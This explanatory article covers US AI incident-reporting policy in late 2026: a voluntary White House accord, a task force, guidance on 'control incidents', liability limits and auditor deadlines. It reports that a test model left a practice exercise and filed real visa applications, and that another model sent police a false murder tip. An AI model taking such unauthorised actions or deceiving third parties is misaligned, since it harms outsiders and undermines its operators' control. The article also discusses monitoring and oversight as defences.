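On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, which can apply both before and after release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

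Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first case came from Anthropic, which reported in October that a model it was testing had left a practice exercise and submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's real website. Another model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

On 9 October the Force said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, pointed out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what penalties companies would face. Officials said only that they would not tolerate an AI company hiding an incident, whereas a carmaker that hides a defect faces a fine set by law.

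A week later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also want to hear about near misses, which neither the American crash-reporting order for driving software nor the EU's rules on serious incidents cover. They advise developers to preserve evidence, find the cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

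The guidance applies to training and testing, so it covers models that have not yet gone on sale, which may fall outside the EU's AI Act. It would not have covered the weakness in Fable 5, because that was a jailbreak, which a person has to exploit. The Force plans a separate reporting system for jailbreaks, hacks and other breaches.

A duty to report immediately also does little good if the company notices the problem late. The false tip reached Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. Nearly all of that delay was in D, the time before detection in the formula for harm from a defect. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay far more than a stricter reporting deadline.

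### From threats to limits on liability

A candid incident report can help other developers avoid the same failure, but Hoefer notes that it can also give a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer evidence of what a company knew. Ben-Shahar argued that fear of lawsuits discourages product recalls in the same way.

On 12 November the Force tried to reduce this fear. It recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability, initially for 12 months, for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. A month earlier the Force had warned companies of consequences for not reporting.

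Limited protection could produce more reports, particularly about near misses, which a company might otherwise keep secret. But if the protection also covered the harm, a careless developer could avoid a penalty by reporting promptly. A safer rule would protect what a company writes in its report while leaving the company responsible for repairing the damage. The recommendation was addressed to agencies, so it would not by itself prevent injured people from suing.

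At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). One bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

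### The December deadlines

On 3 December the Accord's six signatories agreed on dates for carrying it out, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
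| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors check whether it is keeping its promises |

The controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended and to stop them from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They could therefore catch a problem like the visa applications during testing, and keep working after a model's release.

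The minimum standards are internal, so each company can decide how strict to make its own, as with California's safety plans. The companies also choose and pay their auditors. They have not agreed on a date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet every December deadline without an auditor examining any of its models.
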